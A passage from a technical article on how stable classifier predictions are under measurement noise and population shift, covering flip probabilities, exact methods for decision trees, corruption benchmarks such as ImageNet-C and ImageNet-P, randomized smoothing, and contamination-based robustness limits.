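| 2.6 °C | No fog | 0.115 | 0.001 |
| 3.0 °C | No fog | 0.023 | 0.0000003 |

The noise in the gap comes from two instruments. Its variance is the sum of their error variances minus twice the covariance, so errors that the instruments share partly cancel. If each instrument's error has a standard deviation of 0.35 °C, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.5 °C when the errors are independent and about 0.2 °C when their correlation is 0.84. Knowing each instrument's precision is therefore not enough to tell which column of the table applies.

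This kind of calculation is older than machine learning. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, compare threshold rules with conformity assessment, in which a laboratory checks whether a measured quantity, such as the concentration of mercury in industrial water, is within a legal limit. The laboratory can report a "conformance probability" along with its verdict. Unlike the legal limit, which is fixed, the threshold of a fog rule has to be estimated from data or experience. Bilson and colleagues point out that this adds uncertainty that standard conformity assessment leaves out. The flip probability also leaves it out, because it is calculated for a classifier whose threshold is already set.

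### Sampling the noise

Most classifiers have curved boundaries and no convenient formula, so Scher and Trügler estimate flip probabilities by Monte Carlo sampling (simulation with random numbers). They draw many random noise values from the assumed distribution, add each one separately to the recorded input, and run the classifier on every noisy copy. The estimate is the share of copies that get a different class from the original.

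For the reading of 2.6 °C and noise of 0.5 °C, about 1,150 of 10,000 noisy copies should trigger a warning. With n copies, the estimated flip probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.3 percentage points here. The method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

The same procedure also works for features that are categories. An observer might write "haze" instead of "mist", so the tester needs a table giving the probability of each such error instead of a normal distribution. If the model predicts a number instead of a class, the tester has to choose a tolerance and count only changes that exceed it as flips.

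### Exact results for decision trees

Sampling error can be avoided for classifiers with simple enough boundaries. A decision tree classifies a case by comparing one feature with one threshold at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes. Schweimer and Scher use all the thresholds for each feature to cut the space of inputs into boxes. The number of boxes is the product of (thresholds + 1) over all the features, so two thresholds for air temperature and three for dew point give 3 × 4 = 12 boxes.

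Every input in a box gets the same class. To calculate the stability of a prediction, Schweimer and Scher find the boxes with the same class as the recorded input, integrate the noise density over each one, and add up the results. If the errors in different features are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one probability per feature. Correlated normal errors require a numerical routine. Other distributions can be used if transforming each feature makes them normal.

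The method extends to random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The thresholds of all the trees define the boxes, and the whole forest classifies each box. Averaging the stabilities of the individual trees would be simpler but gives wrong answers. Suppose a forest of three trees decides by majority, all three predict fog, and each would change its vote on 10% of noisy copies. If they all change on the same copies, the forest's prediction changes with probability 10%. If they change on different copies, at most one vote changes on any copy, so the forest's prediction never changes.

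Schweimer and Scher tested the method on Iris, a classic dataset for predicting a flower's species from four measurements. They trained a decision tree with up to four levels of questions and assumed independent errors with a variance of 0.1 in each measurement. Stability ranged from 0.567 to 0.9999 across the 15 test flowers. It was above 0.9 for nine predictions and below 0.6 for two, so a single figure for the whole tree would have hidden a large difference between flowers. The noise level was only an illustration, and all 15 predictions would have been more stable with better measurements.

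On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Schweimer and Scher had to integrate over 5,736 to 48,128 boxes per image, even after shrinking the images to 5 × 5 pixels and using only five shallow trees. This took 153 to 927 seconds. They then skipped boxes outside a region containing at least 99% of the noise, which can change the result by at most one percentage point. That reduced the time to between 1 and 99 seconds and hardly changed the results.

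With more features or bigger forests, there can be too many boxes to store. A forest that used just one threshold for each of 100 features would have 2¹⁰⁰ boxes, or about 10³⁰. The number gets this large because the forest's trees have to be combined. A single tree doesn't need the grid, because each of its final answers already corresponds to one box, and a tree with six levels of questions has at most 64 boxes.

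Scher and Trügler suggested numerical integration for classifiers with known boundaries and expected it to work in principle with many features. Schweimer and Scher tried this with an ordinary software package, but the results were often unstable, especially for inputs in large boxes. Random sampling is therefore still the safer choice when the noise has no convenient formula.

### Distance to the boundary

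Researchers who study adversarial changes usually measure robustness by the distance from an input to its closest adversarial example, which is the nearest point across the decision boundary. Researchers who want to explain a decision look for the same point but call it a counterfactual, as in "the loan would have been approved if your income had been €2,000 higher".

If the boundary is flat and every feature has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the formula above reduces to Φ(distance/σ). Ranking predictions by distance then gives the same order as ranking them by stability. Scher and Trügler show that the two rankings can differ if the boundary is curved or the noise varies by direction.

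A corner in the boundary is enough. Suppose an improved fog rule gives a warning only if the gap is below 2.0 °C and the wind is below 3 m/s, and the noise is independent with standard deviations of 0.5 °C and 0.5 m/s. The three readings below are all about one standard deviation from the boundary:

| Recorded gap | Recorded wind | Prediction | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.35 °C | 3.35 m/s | No fog | 0.94 |
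| 1.5 °C | 0.5 m/s | Fog | 0.84 |
| 1.5 °C | 2.5 m/s | Fog | 0.71 |

In the last reading, an error in either instrument can cancel the warning. In the middle one, the wind is so far below its limit that only an error in the gap can change the prediction. The first reading is outside the corner, so both instruments would have to err in the wrong direction at once to change the prediction. The distance to the boundary depends only on the nearest boundary point, so it doesn't capture these differences.

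The direction of the noise affects the flip probability even where the boundary is straight. At a recorded gap of 2.6 °C, the nearest point on the boundary of the original fog rule is 0.42 °C away on the plane of temperature and dew point, regardless of how the sensors' errors are correlated. But the flip probability is 0.115 if the errors are independent and 0.001 if they have a correlation of 0.84. Measuring distance in standard deviations of the noise would account for this correlation but not for the corner in the boundary, since the three readings in the table are already equally far from the boundary in those units. Scher and Trügler also consider rating each prediction by the noise density at the nearest boundary point, which fails for the same reason.

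Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, random noise usually has to be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the class, where d is the number of features. Most of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, so only about 1/√d of its length helps to cross it. For ImageNet photographs, √d is roughly 400, so a prediction can be very easy to attack and still be stable under camera noise.

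Fawzi and colleagues tested a more general version of the result on four image networks. They let an attacker choose the worst change, but only within a randomly chosen set of m directions, for which the theory predicts a factor of √(d/m). With m between 1% and 100% of d, the average factor stayed within 10% of the prediction. The predicted factor explains why small distances need not cause alarm, but it is the same for every image, so it doesn't change their ranking. Differences in ranking must come from curved boundaries or from noise that varies in size or direction.

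A classifier's stability under noise can provide a guarantee against attacks for a second classifier built from it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaces a classifier with a "smoothed" one that returns the class the original most often assigns to noisy copies of the input. If that class has a probability of at least p, where p is over one half, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed prediction. With p = 0.99, that distance is 2.33σ. The guarantee doesn't cover the original classifier, which may have an adversarial example much closer to the input.

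Which measure to use depends on where the errors come from. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that when nobody is attacking, it is too strict to demand the same answer for every nearby input, because some of those inputs hardly ever occur. But Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are if there is a capable attacker, who needs only one, even if noise would never produce it.

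### Iris, Ionosphere and the Graz airport

Scher and Trügler compared adversarial distance with stability on three datasets. For Iris, they reduced the task to two classes and trained a random forest of ten trees. For Ionosphere, a dataset of radar measurements with 32 usable features, they trained a neural network. For both datasets, they assumed that noise followed the same normal distribution for every test case, and they tried several noise levels. They drew 10,000 noisy copies of each test case and repeated the calculation 20 times. The repeats' results correlated above 0.999, so sampling error was negligible.

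On both datasets, distance and stability ranked some test cases differently. This is more informative than an imperfect correlation, which could occur even if the rankings matched, because stability can't exceed 1. Moving an already safe input further from the boundary therefore increases its distance but barely changes its stability. The correlation also varied with the assumed noise level, and the noise in a real application may not be at the level where distance works best.

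Some of the disagreement may be due to the way Scher and Trügler measured distance. Finding the nearest boundary point is a hard optimization problem, and the programs they used solve it only approximately. One program had trouble converging on the Ionosphere data, so they switched to another. They recognize that such errors make distance an even worse guide to stability. Because of these errors, the experiments don't show how much reordering would remain if the distances were exact, though the corner example shows that some can.

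They then replaced the independent noise with noise that had randomly chosen correlations but the same total variance. This made a noticeable difference on Iris and very little on Ionosphere, possibly because Iris has fewer features. For a linear classifier, a random covariance matrix of the kind they used would typically change the variance of the noise in the score by about 58% with four features but only 25% with 32, because the effects of many random correlations tend to average out. But real correlations aren't random. Instruments that share a power supply or stand in the same sunlight may all err in the same direction, and that can matter however many instruments there are.

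The ten weather variables in the airport experiment came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, rather than directly from sensors. For each hour, ERA5 provides a best guess and ten alternative versions whose spread indicates the uncertainty. Scher and Trügler trained their network on the best guesses and used the ten versions to estimate a separate noise covariance matrix for each hour in the test set. Many predictions had a stability close to 1, and none was below 0.5.

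They describe the absence of values below 0.5 as interesting and point out that it need not hold for every good classifier. One would expect it if the boundary is fairly flat. With two classes, a flat boundary and symmetric noise, at least half of the noise moves the input away from the boundary or parallel to it, so stability can't be less than one half. Stability can be lower near a corner. For example, a warning just inside the corner of the improved fog rule stays a warning only if both errors go in the right direction, which has a probability of 1/4. The airport result therefore suggests that the network's boundary doesn't bend sharply around the test cases on the scale of the noise, but it isn't evidence that the network predicts visibility well.

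This experiment estimates noise from ten versions of ten variables. The ten versions' deviations from their average always add up to zero, so the covariance matrix has rank 9 at most, and the estimated noise is exactly zero in at least one direction in the space of inputs. If the boundary lies in that direction, the prediction will appear more stable than it is, and repeating the simulation won't reveal the problem.

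The estimates in the other directions are also rough. A standard deviation calculated from ten independent values has a typical error of about 24%. In the fog example, the true value could easily be 0.38 or 0.62 °C instead of the estimated 0.5 °C, which would make the flip probability at 2.6 °C 0.06 or 0.17 instead of 0.115. Scher and Trügler again repeated the simulation 20 times, with correlations above 0.999, but every repeat used the same estimated covariances. The repeats therefore show that 10,000 noisy copies were enough for the assumed noise, but they don't show whether that assumption was correct.

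### What gets harder with many features

Monte Carlo sampling can accurately estimate the probability that noise flips a prediction, even when the input has many features. Each noisy copy of the input either changes class or doesn't, so the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the flip probability and n is the number of copies. With 10,000 copies, it is at most half a percentage point, whether the input has two features or two million. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters doesn't become less accurate because the voters differ in more respects. Scher and Trügler say that Monte Carlo sampling is "bound to fail" with many features because exploring the whole region around an input would take far too many samples. They are right about the number of samples that would take, but estimating a flip probability doesn't require exploring the whole region.

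More features make each run of the classifier slower, but they don't increase the number of runs needed for a given standard error. The evidence supports this. Schweimer and Scher compared their box method with a million random samples per prediction, using decision trees and MNIST images of up to 10 × 10 pixels. The differences were negligible, starting in the third decimal place. They concluded that sampling still works well with 100 features and that more would be needed to see a difference. This wasn't a very demanding test, because a tree with six levels has at most 63 splits and so can use at most 63 of the 100 pixels. Cohen and colleagues ran a much harder test, using 100,000 noisy copies to estimate class probabilities for each of 500 full-size ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 features. Each photograph took 110 seconds on one graphics processor.

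Noise becomes harder to describe as the number of features grows. A covariance matrix for d features has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, which means 55 for the ten weather variables but 307,720 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. A tester can avoid specifying them all by assuming that the pixels have independent errors of the same size, as Cohen and colleagues did. That was reasonable for their purpose because they chose the noise themselves to build a smoothed classifier. But it is a poor description of a dirty lens or a shaking camera, which affects many neighbouring pixels together. Scher and Trügler suggest reducing the number of features by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most, though they warn that this would miss independent pixel noise almost entirely.

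Rare flips are the other difficulty. If none of 10,000 noisy copies changes class, the flip probability is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but it could still be 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a billion. The difference hardly matters for a single fog warning, but it may matter a great deal for a car that classifies thousands of images on every trip. Estimating a flip probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million copies.

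Webb and colleagues reduce the computation needed with multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. They start with, for example, 10,000 noisy copies and keep the tenth that come closest to changing class. They duplicate these until there are 10,000 again, move each one at random without letting it fall below the level already reached, and again keep the closest tenth. Each round represents a factor of ten, so six rounds are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method requires the classifier's scores, not just its predicted classes, to determine which copies are closest.

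They tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that the network was supposed to have for given ranges of inputs. Exact methods showed that 172 of these properties failed for some input. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the 172, while splitting found them all. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for ordinary sampling. However, Cohen and colleagues decided against splitting because it seemed to lack formal guarantees. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) shows how to get guarantees from random samples, as upper bounds on the probability of misclassification that hold with high confidence. The method works with any noise distribution and any type of network.

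The number of features can matter when flips are rare. Another common technique, importance sampling, draws more of the noise that is likely to change the class and then corrects for the oversampling. It is efficient only if the tester knows which noise that is. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applies the technique to one handwritten digit with normally distributed noise in all 784 pixels. Even for a small network with two layers of 20 neurons, the sampling would have to concentrate around a huge number of distinct noise patterns. Webb and colleagues likewise found that splitting needed more random steps on colour photographs than on MNIST digits, which have about a quarter as many features. So Scher and Trügler's warning has some merit for flip probabilities of one in a million, but not for the probabilities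 of several per cent that would make someone doubt a fog warning.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

At a recorded gap of 3.0 °C and with noise of 0.2 °C, the fog rule's prediction of clear air has a stability of 0.9999997, but at the airport with the burning fields, visibility was poor in 40% of the hours with that gap. Better instruments would not prevent these errors, because the rule does not take smoke into account. Conversely, an unstable prediction, such as the warning at a gap of 1.9 °C, may well be correct.

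Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in a learned classifier's predictions: errors in the training data, classes that the recorded features can't fully separate, the choice of model, the values of its fitted parameters, and measurement error in the new input. The flip probability covers only the last. The smoke is an example of features that can't separate the classes. Anyone who reads a stability of 99% as a 99% chance of being right is assuming that the other four sources don't matter.

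An accurate flip probability also requires a correct description of the noise, including its average. Suppose the instruments have a constant offset that makes every gap look 0.5 °C wider than it is. A recorded gap of 2.6 °C corresponds to a true gap of about 2.1 °C. With random noise of 0.2 °C, a calculation that ignores the offset gives a flip probability of 0.001, but the correct figure is 0.31.

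Stability is still useful when someone disputes the input rather than the rule. Scher and Trügler give the example of insurance, where a customer may challenge an individual prediction. Suppose an insurer charges more to applicants whose systolic blood pressure is 140 or above, and a single measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 8. An applicant with a reading of 143 would have a flip probability of 35%, compared with 0.09% for one with a reading of 165. The insurer's overall accuracy in predicting claims is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help settle either complaint. But only the first applicant has a good reason to ask for another measurement.

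Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise. If the first applicant took four independent readings and they again averaged 143, the standard deviation of the average would be 4 and the flip probability would fall to 23%. Averaging four readings from the same badly calibrated cuff would not reduce its offset.

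## Noise applied to a whole test set

A tester can also add noise to every input in a test set and report one average. In the fog example, the recorded gaps were 0.4, 1.9, 2.6 and 3.0 °C. With noise of 0.5 °C, their flip probabilities average 14%, and the 1.9 °C reading accounts for three quarters of the total. Like a shift benchmark, this average describes the whole classifier, but it is calculated from changes to individual inputs.

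### Corrupted photographs

The best-known benchmarks of this kind use images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs that a program has corrupted in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects, such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Where possible, the program also varies the effect from image to image, for example by generating a different fog cloud for each one. The labels stay the same, so a tester can count errors.

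Fog hides objects more than extra brightness does, so a plain average of the error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a baseline model, AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)].

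AlexNet's error on foggy images averaged 81.9% over the five severities. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, averaged about 54%, so its corruption error for fog is 54/81.9, or 66%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7%, with individual values ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur.

A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on clean images. A second measure, the relative mCE, subtracts each model's clean error first. Fog added about 30 points to ResNet-50's clean error of 23.9% and about 38 points to AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 79%. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the ratio was 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

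That conclusion depends on measuring lost accuracy in percentage points, which counts against accurate models because they have more points to lose. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's relative score was 104%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. But the noise divided AlexNet's odds of being right by about 10 and ResNet-50's by about 8, so ResNet-50 lost less on the scale that Taori and colleagues use for effective robustness.

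### Sequences of slightly changed images

ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark, measures whether predictions change, not whether they are right. It has ten kinds of small change, and each test case is a sequence of more than 30 frames made from one photograph. With m sequences of n frames, the average flip rate is

(number of comparisons in which the predicted class changes) / [m(n − 1)].

Hendrycks and Dietterich call this figure a flip probability, but it is an average over many images, unlike the flip probability of one input. Their "flip rate" is this figure divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of the flip rates for the ten kinds of change.

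Suppose there are 100 sequences, each with a clean photograph and 30 copies with slight Gaussian noise, for a total of 3,000 comparisons. At the rates Hendrycks and Dietterich measured, AlexNet would change its answer in about 710 of them (23.65%) and ResNet-50 in about 420 (14%). ResNet-50's normalized flip rate for this noise, which is its rate divided by AlexNet's, is therefore 59%.

In the two kinds of noise sequence, the classifier's answer for each noisy frame is compared with its answer for the clean photograph. In the other eight kinds, such as a picture that slowly rotates, each frame slightly alters the one before it, and the answers for neighbouring frames are compared. Comparing neighbours penalises a classifier whose answer keeps changing, but barely penalises one whose answer changes once and stays changed. If a classifier answers "teapot" for the first of 31 frames and "vase"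 for the rest, only one of the 30 comparisons counts as a flip, although all 30 later answers differ from the first.

Some of the 2019 scores, in per cent, were:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
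| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

VGG-19 changed its answers less than ResNet-18 but made more errors on corrupted images. Techniques for improving robustness can also help on one benchmark but not the other. Networks that process an image at several scales had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 but no noticeable advantage on ImageNet-P. Conversely, a training method designed to resist adversarial attacks cut the flip rate by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P, even though attackers had already found a way around it.

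### Scores since 2019

Later models have done much better on ImageNet-C. *DINOv2* (2023) gives a score of 45.3 for OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP trained on about two billion web images, and 56.6 and 61.4 for two models trained on ImageNet alone. In each case, only the final layer was trained on ImageNet's labels. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model was the most robust to these corruptions of those compared.

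Researchers now also apply the mCE to models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) does this with 49 types of corruption. The best model on the MMBench question set was Qwen3-VL-30B, which made 62.9% as many errors as the reference model. On the MMMU-Pro question set, the best was InternVL3.5-14B, with 85.0%.

These figures mean little without their baselines. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides each model's errors by those of a network called VGG16-BN instead of AlexNet's. Its best model scored 0.75 and its worst 1.85, although the worst was over 97% accurate on clean characters. The 0.75 can't be compared directly with ResNet-50's 76.7%, close as they are, because the two scores use different baselines and different images.

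Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, but the choice can change a ranking. Suppose classifier A is wrong on 20% of brightened images and 60% of foggy ones, and classifier B is wrong on 40% and 45%. Each classifier's error rate on each type of image is divided by the baseline's, and the results are averaged, so a lower score is better. Against a baseline with errors of 40% and 80%, A scores 62.5% and B scores 78.1%, so A looks more robust. Against a baseline with errors of 80% and 50%, A scores 72.5% and B scores 70%, so B looks more robust.

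Recent flip rates vary widely. In *Prune-and-Merge* (2026), rotating images changed the predictions of an ordinary version of the image classifier ViT-Base for 4.7% of them. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. On questions about robot scenes, changes in exposure, a smudged lens or motion blur flipped between 15% and 33% of their answers. The tasks and strengths of distortion differed, so these figures don't show that one kind of model is more stable than the other. Newer models can still be unstable, however. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that six large image models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to nine kinds of common edit, such as compression and changes in contrast.

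### What the average hides

An average over corruptions can hide large differences between them. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C averaged 25.7%, but it was 13.0% with Gaussian noise and 55.0% with extra brightness. TDA, a method that adapts CLIP while it is in use, barely changed the average (25.8%), but it raised accuracy on pixelated images from 33.0% to 38.8% and lowered it on images with Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6%.

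The average also hides differences between inputs, and these matter more to someone who has to rely on a single prediction. Suppose two classifiers both have an average flip rate of 10%. In the first, noise always flips the prediction for one input in ten and never flips the others. In the second, every input has a flip probability of 10%. (Symmetric noise near a flat boundary can't flip a prediction every time, but a one-sided corruption such as added fog can.) If the noise is independent from one copy to the next, the classifiers differ as follows:

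| | One input in ten always flips | Every input flips one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10% | 10% |
| Inputs for which two noisy copies both flip | 10% | 1% |
| Inputs with at least one flip in 30 noisy copies | 10% | 96% |
| Inputs for which most of three noisy copies flip | 10% | 2.8% |

The sensible approach with the first classifier is to find the fragile tenth of the inputs and treat those predictions with suspicion. A majority vote over three measurements would not help. The second classifier has no fragile group, but a majority vote would remove most of its flips.

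One noisy copy of each input isn't enough to tell these classifiers apart, but two are. If p is an input's flip probability, the share of inputs for which both copies flip is the average of p². This equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p between inputs. The average p is 0.10 for both classifiers, so subtracting 0.10² = 0.01 from each one's share leaves a variance of 0.09 for the first and zero for the second.

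For this reason, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports both the share of all trials in which the answer changes and the share of images for which it changes at least once. The second figure needs some care because it grows with the number of trials per image. For the classifier whose answer flips one time in ten on every input, it would be 19% with two noisy copies per image and 96% with 30.

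Identifying which individual inputs are fragile takes more copies. An input with a 10% flip probability has a 59% chance of producing no flips in five noisy copies. Similarly, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a language model, whose answers vary even when the prompt doesn't, may later fail on a prompt that produced no failures in a few tries.

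### Why a list of corruptions doesn't describe a sensor

Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of robustness weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world, but the mCE counts all 15 types equally. Noise makes up 20% of the score and blur 27% only because the list has three kinds of noise and four of blur. The list also has no rotations, shifts in position or objects blocking the view, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out, and adding them would change the scores.

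The mix of corruptions depends on the camera. One fixed above a car park will never produce the blur of a camera rushing towards an object, but it may often be in fog. Suppose ResNet-50 has its usual error of 23.9% in clear weather and 54% in fog. Its overall error would be 25.4% if fog were present 5% of the time and 33.9% if it were present a third of the time, but its mCE is 76.7% in both cases.

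Real faults also occur together. A camera at night might produce a dark, noisy and blurred picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian noise can appear in low light, but their program adds it to ordinary photographs without darkening them. The five severities also have no probabilities attached, so they can't replace the noise density needed to calculate a flip probability. To find that density, someone would have to measure the camera's errors, for example by photographing the same scene repeatedly in different light.

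Developers can also train for a published list of corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask them not to, and supply four extra corruptions for tuning. This helps keep the test fair, but it doesn't make the listed corruptions more like those a given camera produces. Taori and colleagues also found that gains on corruptions seldom carry over to natural shifts.

Noise can also be useful without imitating a sensor. In randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues take a vote among noisy copies of an input to guarantee the prediction against attacks within a certain radius. If the winning class has a probability of at least p₁ and every other class at most p₂, the radius is R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)], where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With two classes, the worst case is a flat boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p₁), and any shorter move leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the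 original side. In that case, a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 requires a p₁ of 97.7%. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with this σ was right on 67% of photographs, and on 49% it was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5, enough to change one pixel by about half its full range. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of photographs had a correct answer guaranteed to a radius of 3. The 49% is an average over the test set, but each photograph has its own radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) surveys later work that extends the guarantee to regions that are longer in some directions than in others.

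### Easy questions asked many times

Language models have made another kind of repeated test common. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A model answers each question four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

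The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter rule, they passed an average of 85.8% of the families, and the best passed 92.4%. If wrong answers were independent of each other, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the families, and one that is right 98% of the time would pass 72%. The actual results are much better, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. But all five models could solve every family when one success in repeated attempts was enough, so they did not fail those families every time.

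Kelly and colleagues ran each original question four times on each of five models and dropped the questions that every model always answered correctly, so the 85.8% does not estimate reliability on everyday questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, although *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that only 79 of the 136 families include images.

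The exam measures consistency, which is different from stability under measurement noise. When a model answers the same question four times, the input is identical, so any variation comes from randomness in how the model generates its answers. The fog rule has no such variation, since it always gives the same answer for the same reading. A variant is a new question whose correct answer may be different, not a faulty recording of the old one. For example, one question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Asking about a different sign would test whether the model can apply the same skill again. A test of measurement noise would keep the sign and the question but blur the photograph as much as a particular camera might.

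## Judging single predictions when the population has changed

To find a flip probability, a tester varies the input and keeps the classifier fixed. A tester can also keep the input fixed and vary the distribution that the classifier learned. Suppose today's fog reading is exactly right but comes from a new airport. The tester can then ask how different that airport could be before fog stopped being the best prediction for this reading. Like a flip probability, the answer applies to a single prediction, but it concerns a change in the population rather than measurement noise.

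### How much change a prediction can withstand

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, showed how to calculate such an answer for generative classifiers. These learn the joint distribution P(c, x) of class c and input x, and predict the class with the highest joint probability for the input at hand. (Dividing by P(x) turns joint probabilities into conditional ones, but it doesn't change which class comes first.)

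Take a generative fog classifier with two features: whether the gap between temperature and dew point is below 1 °C, and whether the air is calm. In its training data, 10% of hours are foggy. The gap is below 1 °C in 60% of foggy hours and 2% of clear ones, and the air is calm in 80% of foggy hours and 30% of clear ones. If the classifier treats the features as independent within each class, then for a calm hour with a small gap

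P(fog, x) = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048

P(no fog, x) = 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0054.

It predicts fog, with a conditional probability of 0.048/0.0534, or 90%.

Now replace P with the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q can be any distribution at all and ε is its share of the new population. Statisticians call this ε-contamination. The most damaging Q consists entirely of calm hours with a small gap and no fog. With this Q, the joint probability of fog shrinks to (1 − ε) × 0.048, while that of no fog becomes (1 − ε) × 0.0054 + ε. Writing Δ for the difference between the original joint probabilities of the best and second-best classes, fog stays ahead as long as (1 − ε)Δ > ε, which means

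ε < Δ/(1 + Δ).

Here Δ is 0.0426, so the limit is 4.1%. If less than 4.1% of the new population is replaced in this way, fog is still the best prediction for this reading, whatever the replacement hours are like. The limit can't exceed one half, because Δ can't exceed 1.

Δ is a difference between joint probabilities, so it depends on how common the input is as well as on how confident the classifier is. Another kind of hour might be ten times rarer but also have a 90% probability of fog. Its joint probabilities would be 0.0048 and 0.00054, which would lower the limit to 0.42%. The classifier is equally confident in both cases, but a much smaller change in the population can overturn its prediction for the rarer hour.

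The 4.1% limit is for the worst case. Adding any number of foggy hours would leave the prediction unchanged. Below the limit, fog is only guaranteed to remain more likely than no fog, so if the change is just under 4.1%, the prediction might be right barely more than half the time. Calculating the limit doesn't involve estimating how much the population has actually changed. Detavernier and De Bock see this as an advantage, since such an estimate usually requires labelled data from the new population. But without one, nobody can tell whether 4.1% is enough, so the limit is mainly useful for ranking predictions.

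### Changing the parts of the distribution

An arbitrary Q ignores the classifier's structure. The fog classifier above is a naive Bayes classifier, so it assumes that features are independent within each class and builds its joint distribution from simpler ones. Detavernier and De Bock's local measure contaminates each of these simpler distributions separately. The example has five: the frequency of fog, and the frequencies of small gaps and of calm air within each class.

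The worst case multiplies every factor for the predicted class by 1 − ε. Every factor p for the runner-up becomes (1 − ε)p + ε. Dividing both products by the powers of 1 − ε and writing t for ε/(1 − ε), the two classes are level when

(0.9 + t)(0.02 + t)(0.3 + t) = 0.048.

The solution is t = 0.1, so ε is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. This percentage and the global limit of 4.1% measure different kinds of change, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the prediction is more robust than the global limit suggested. With more than two classes, the calculation uses the rival class that ties with the predicted class at the smallest ε.

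Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, extended the local method to other ways of changing a distribution q into q′. One limits the total variation distance, ½Σ|q′ − q|, to at most δ. Another limits the chi-squared divergence, Σ(q′ − q)²/q. With δ = 0.05, the three methods allow a single probability to move this far:

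| Kind of change | A probability of 60% | A probability of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | 57% to 62% | 1.9% to 6.9% |
| Total variation | 55% to 65% | 0% to 7% |
| Chi-squared | 49% to 71% | 0% to 5.1% |

A small amount of contamination keeps most of the old distribution, so it can't make a possible event impossible, though the other two can. The chi-squared limit also divides by q, so turning rare events into common ones uses up much of the allowed shift.

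They also applied all three to generative forests, which are random forests extended to learn a joint distribution. Each branching point in a tree has two weights, the probabilities of its branches, and the method perturbs these weights while keeping the trees equally important.

### Whether the robust predictions are the correct ones

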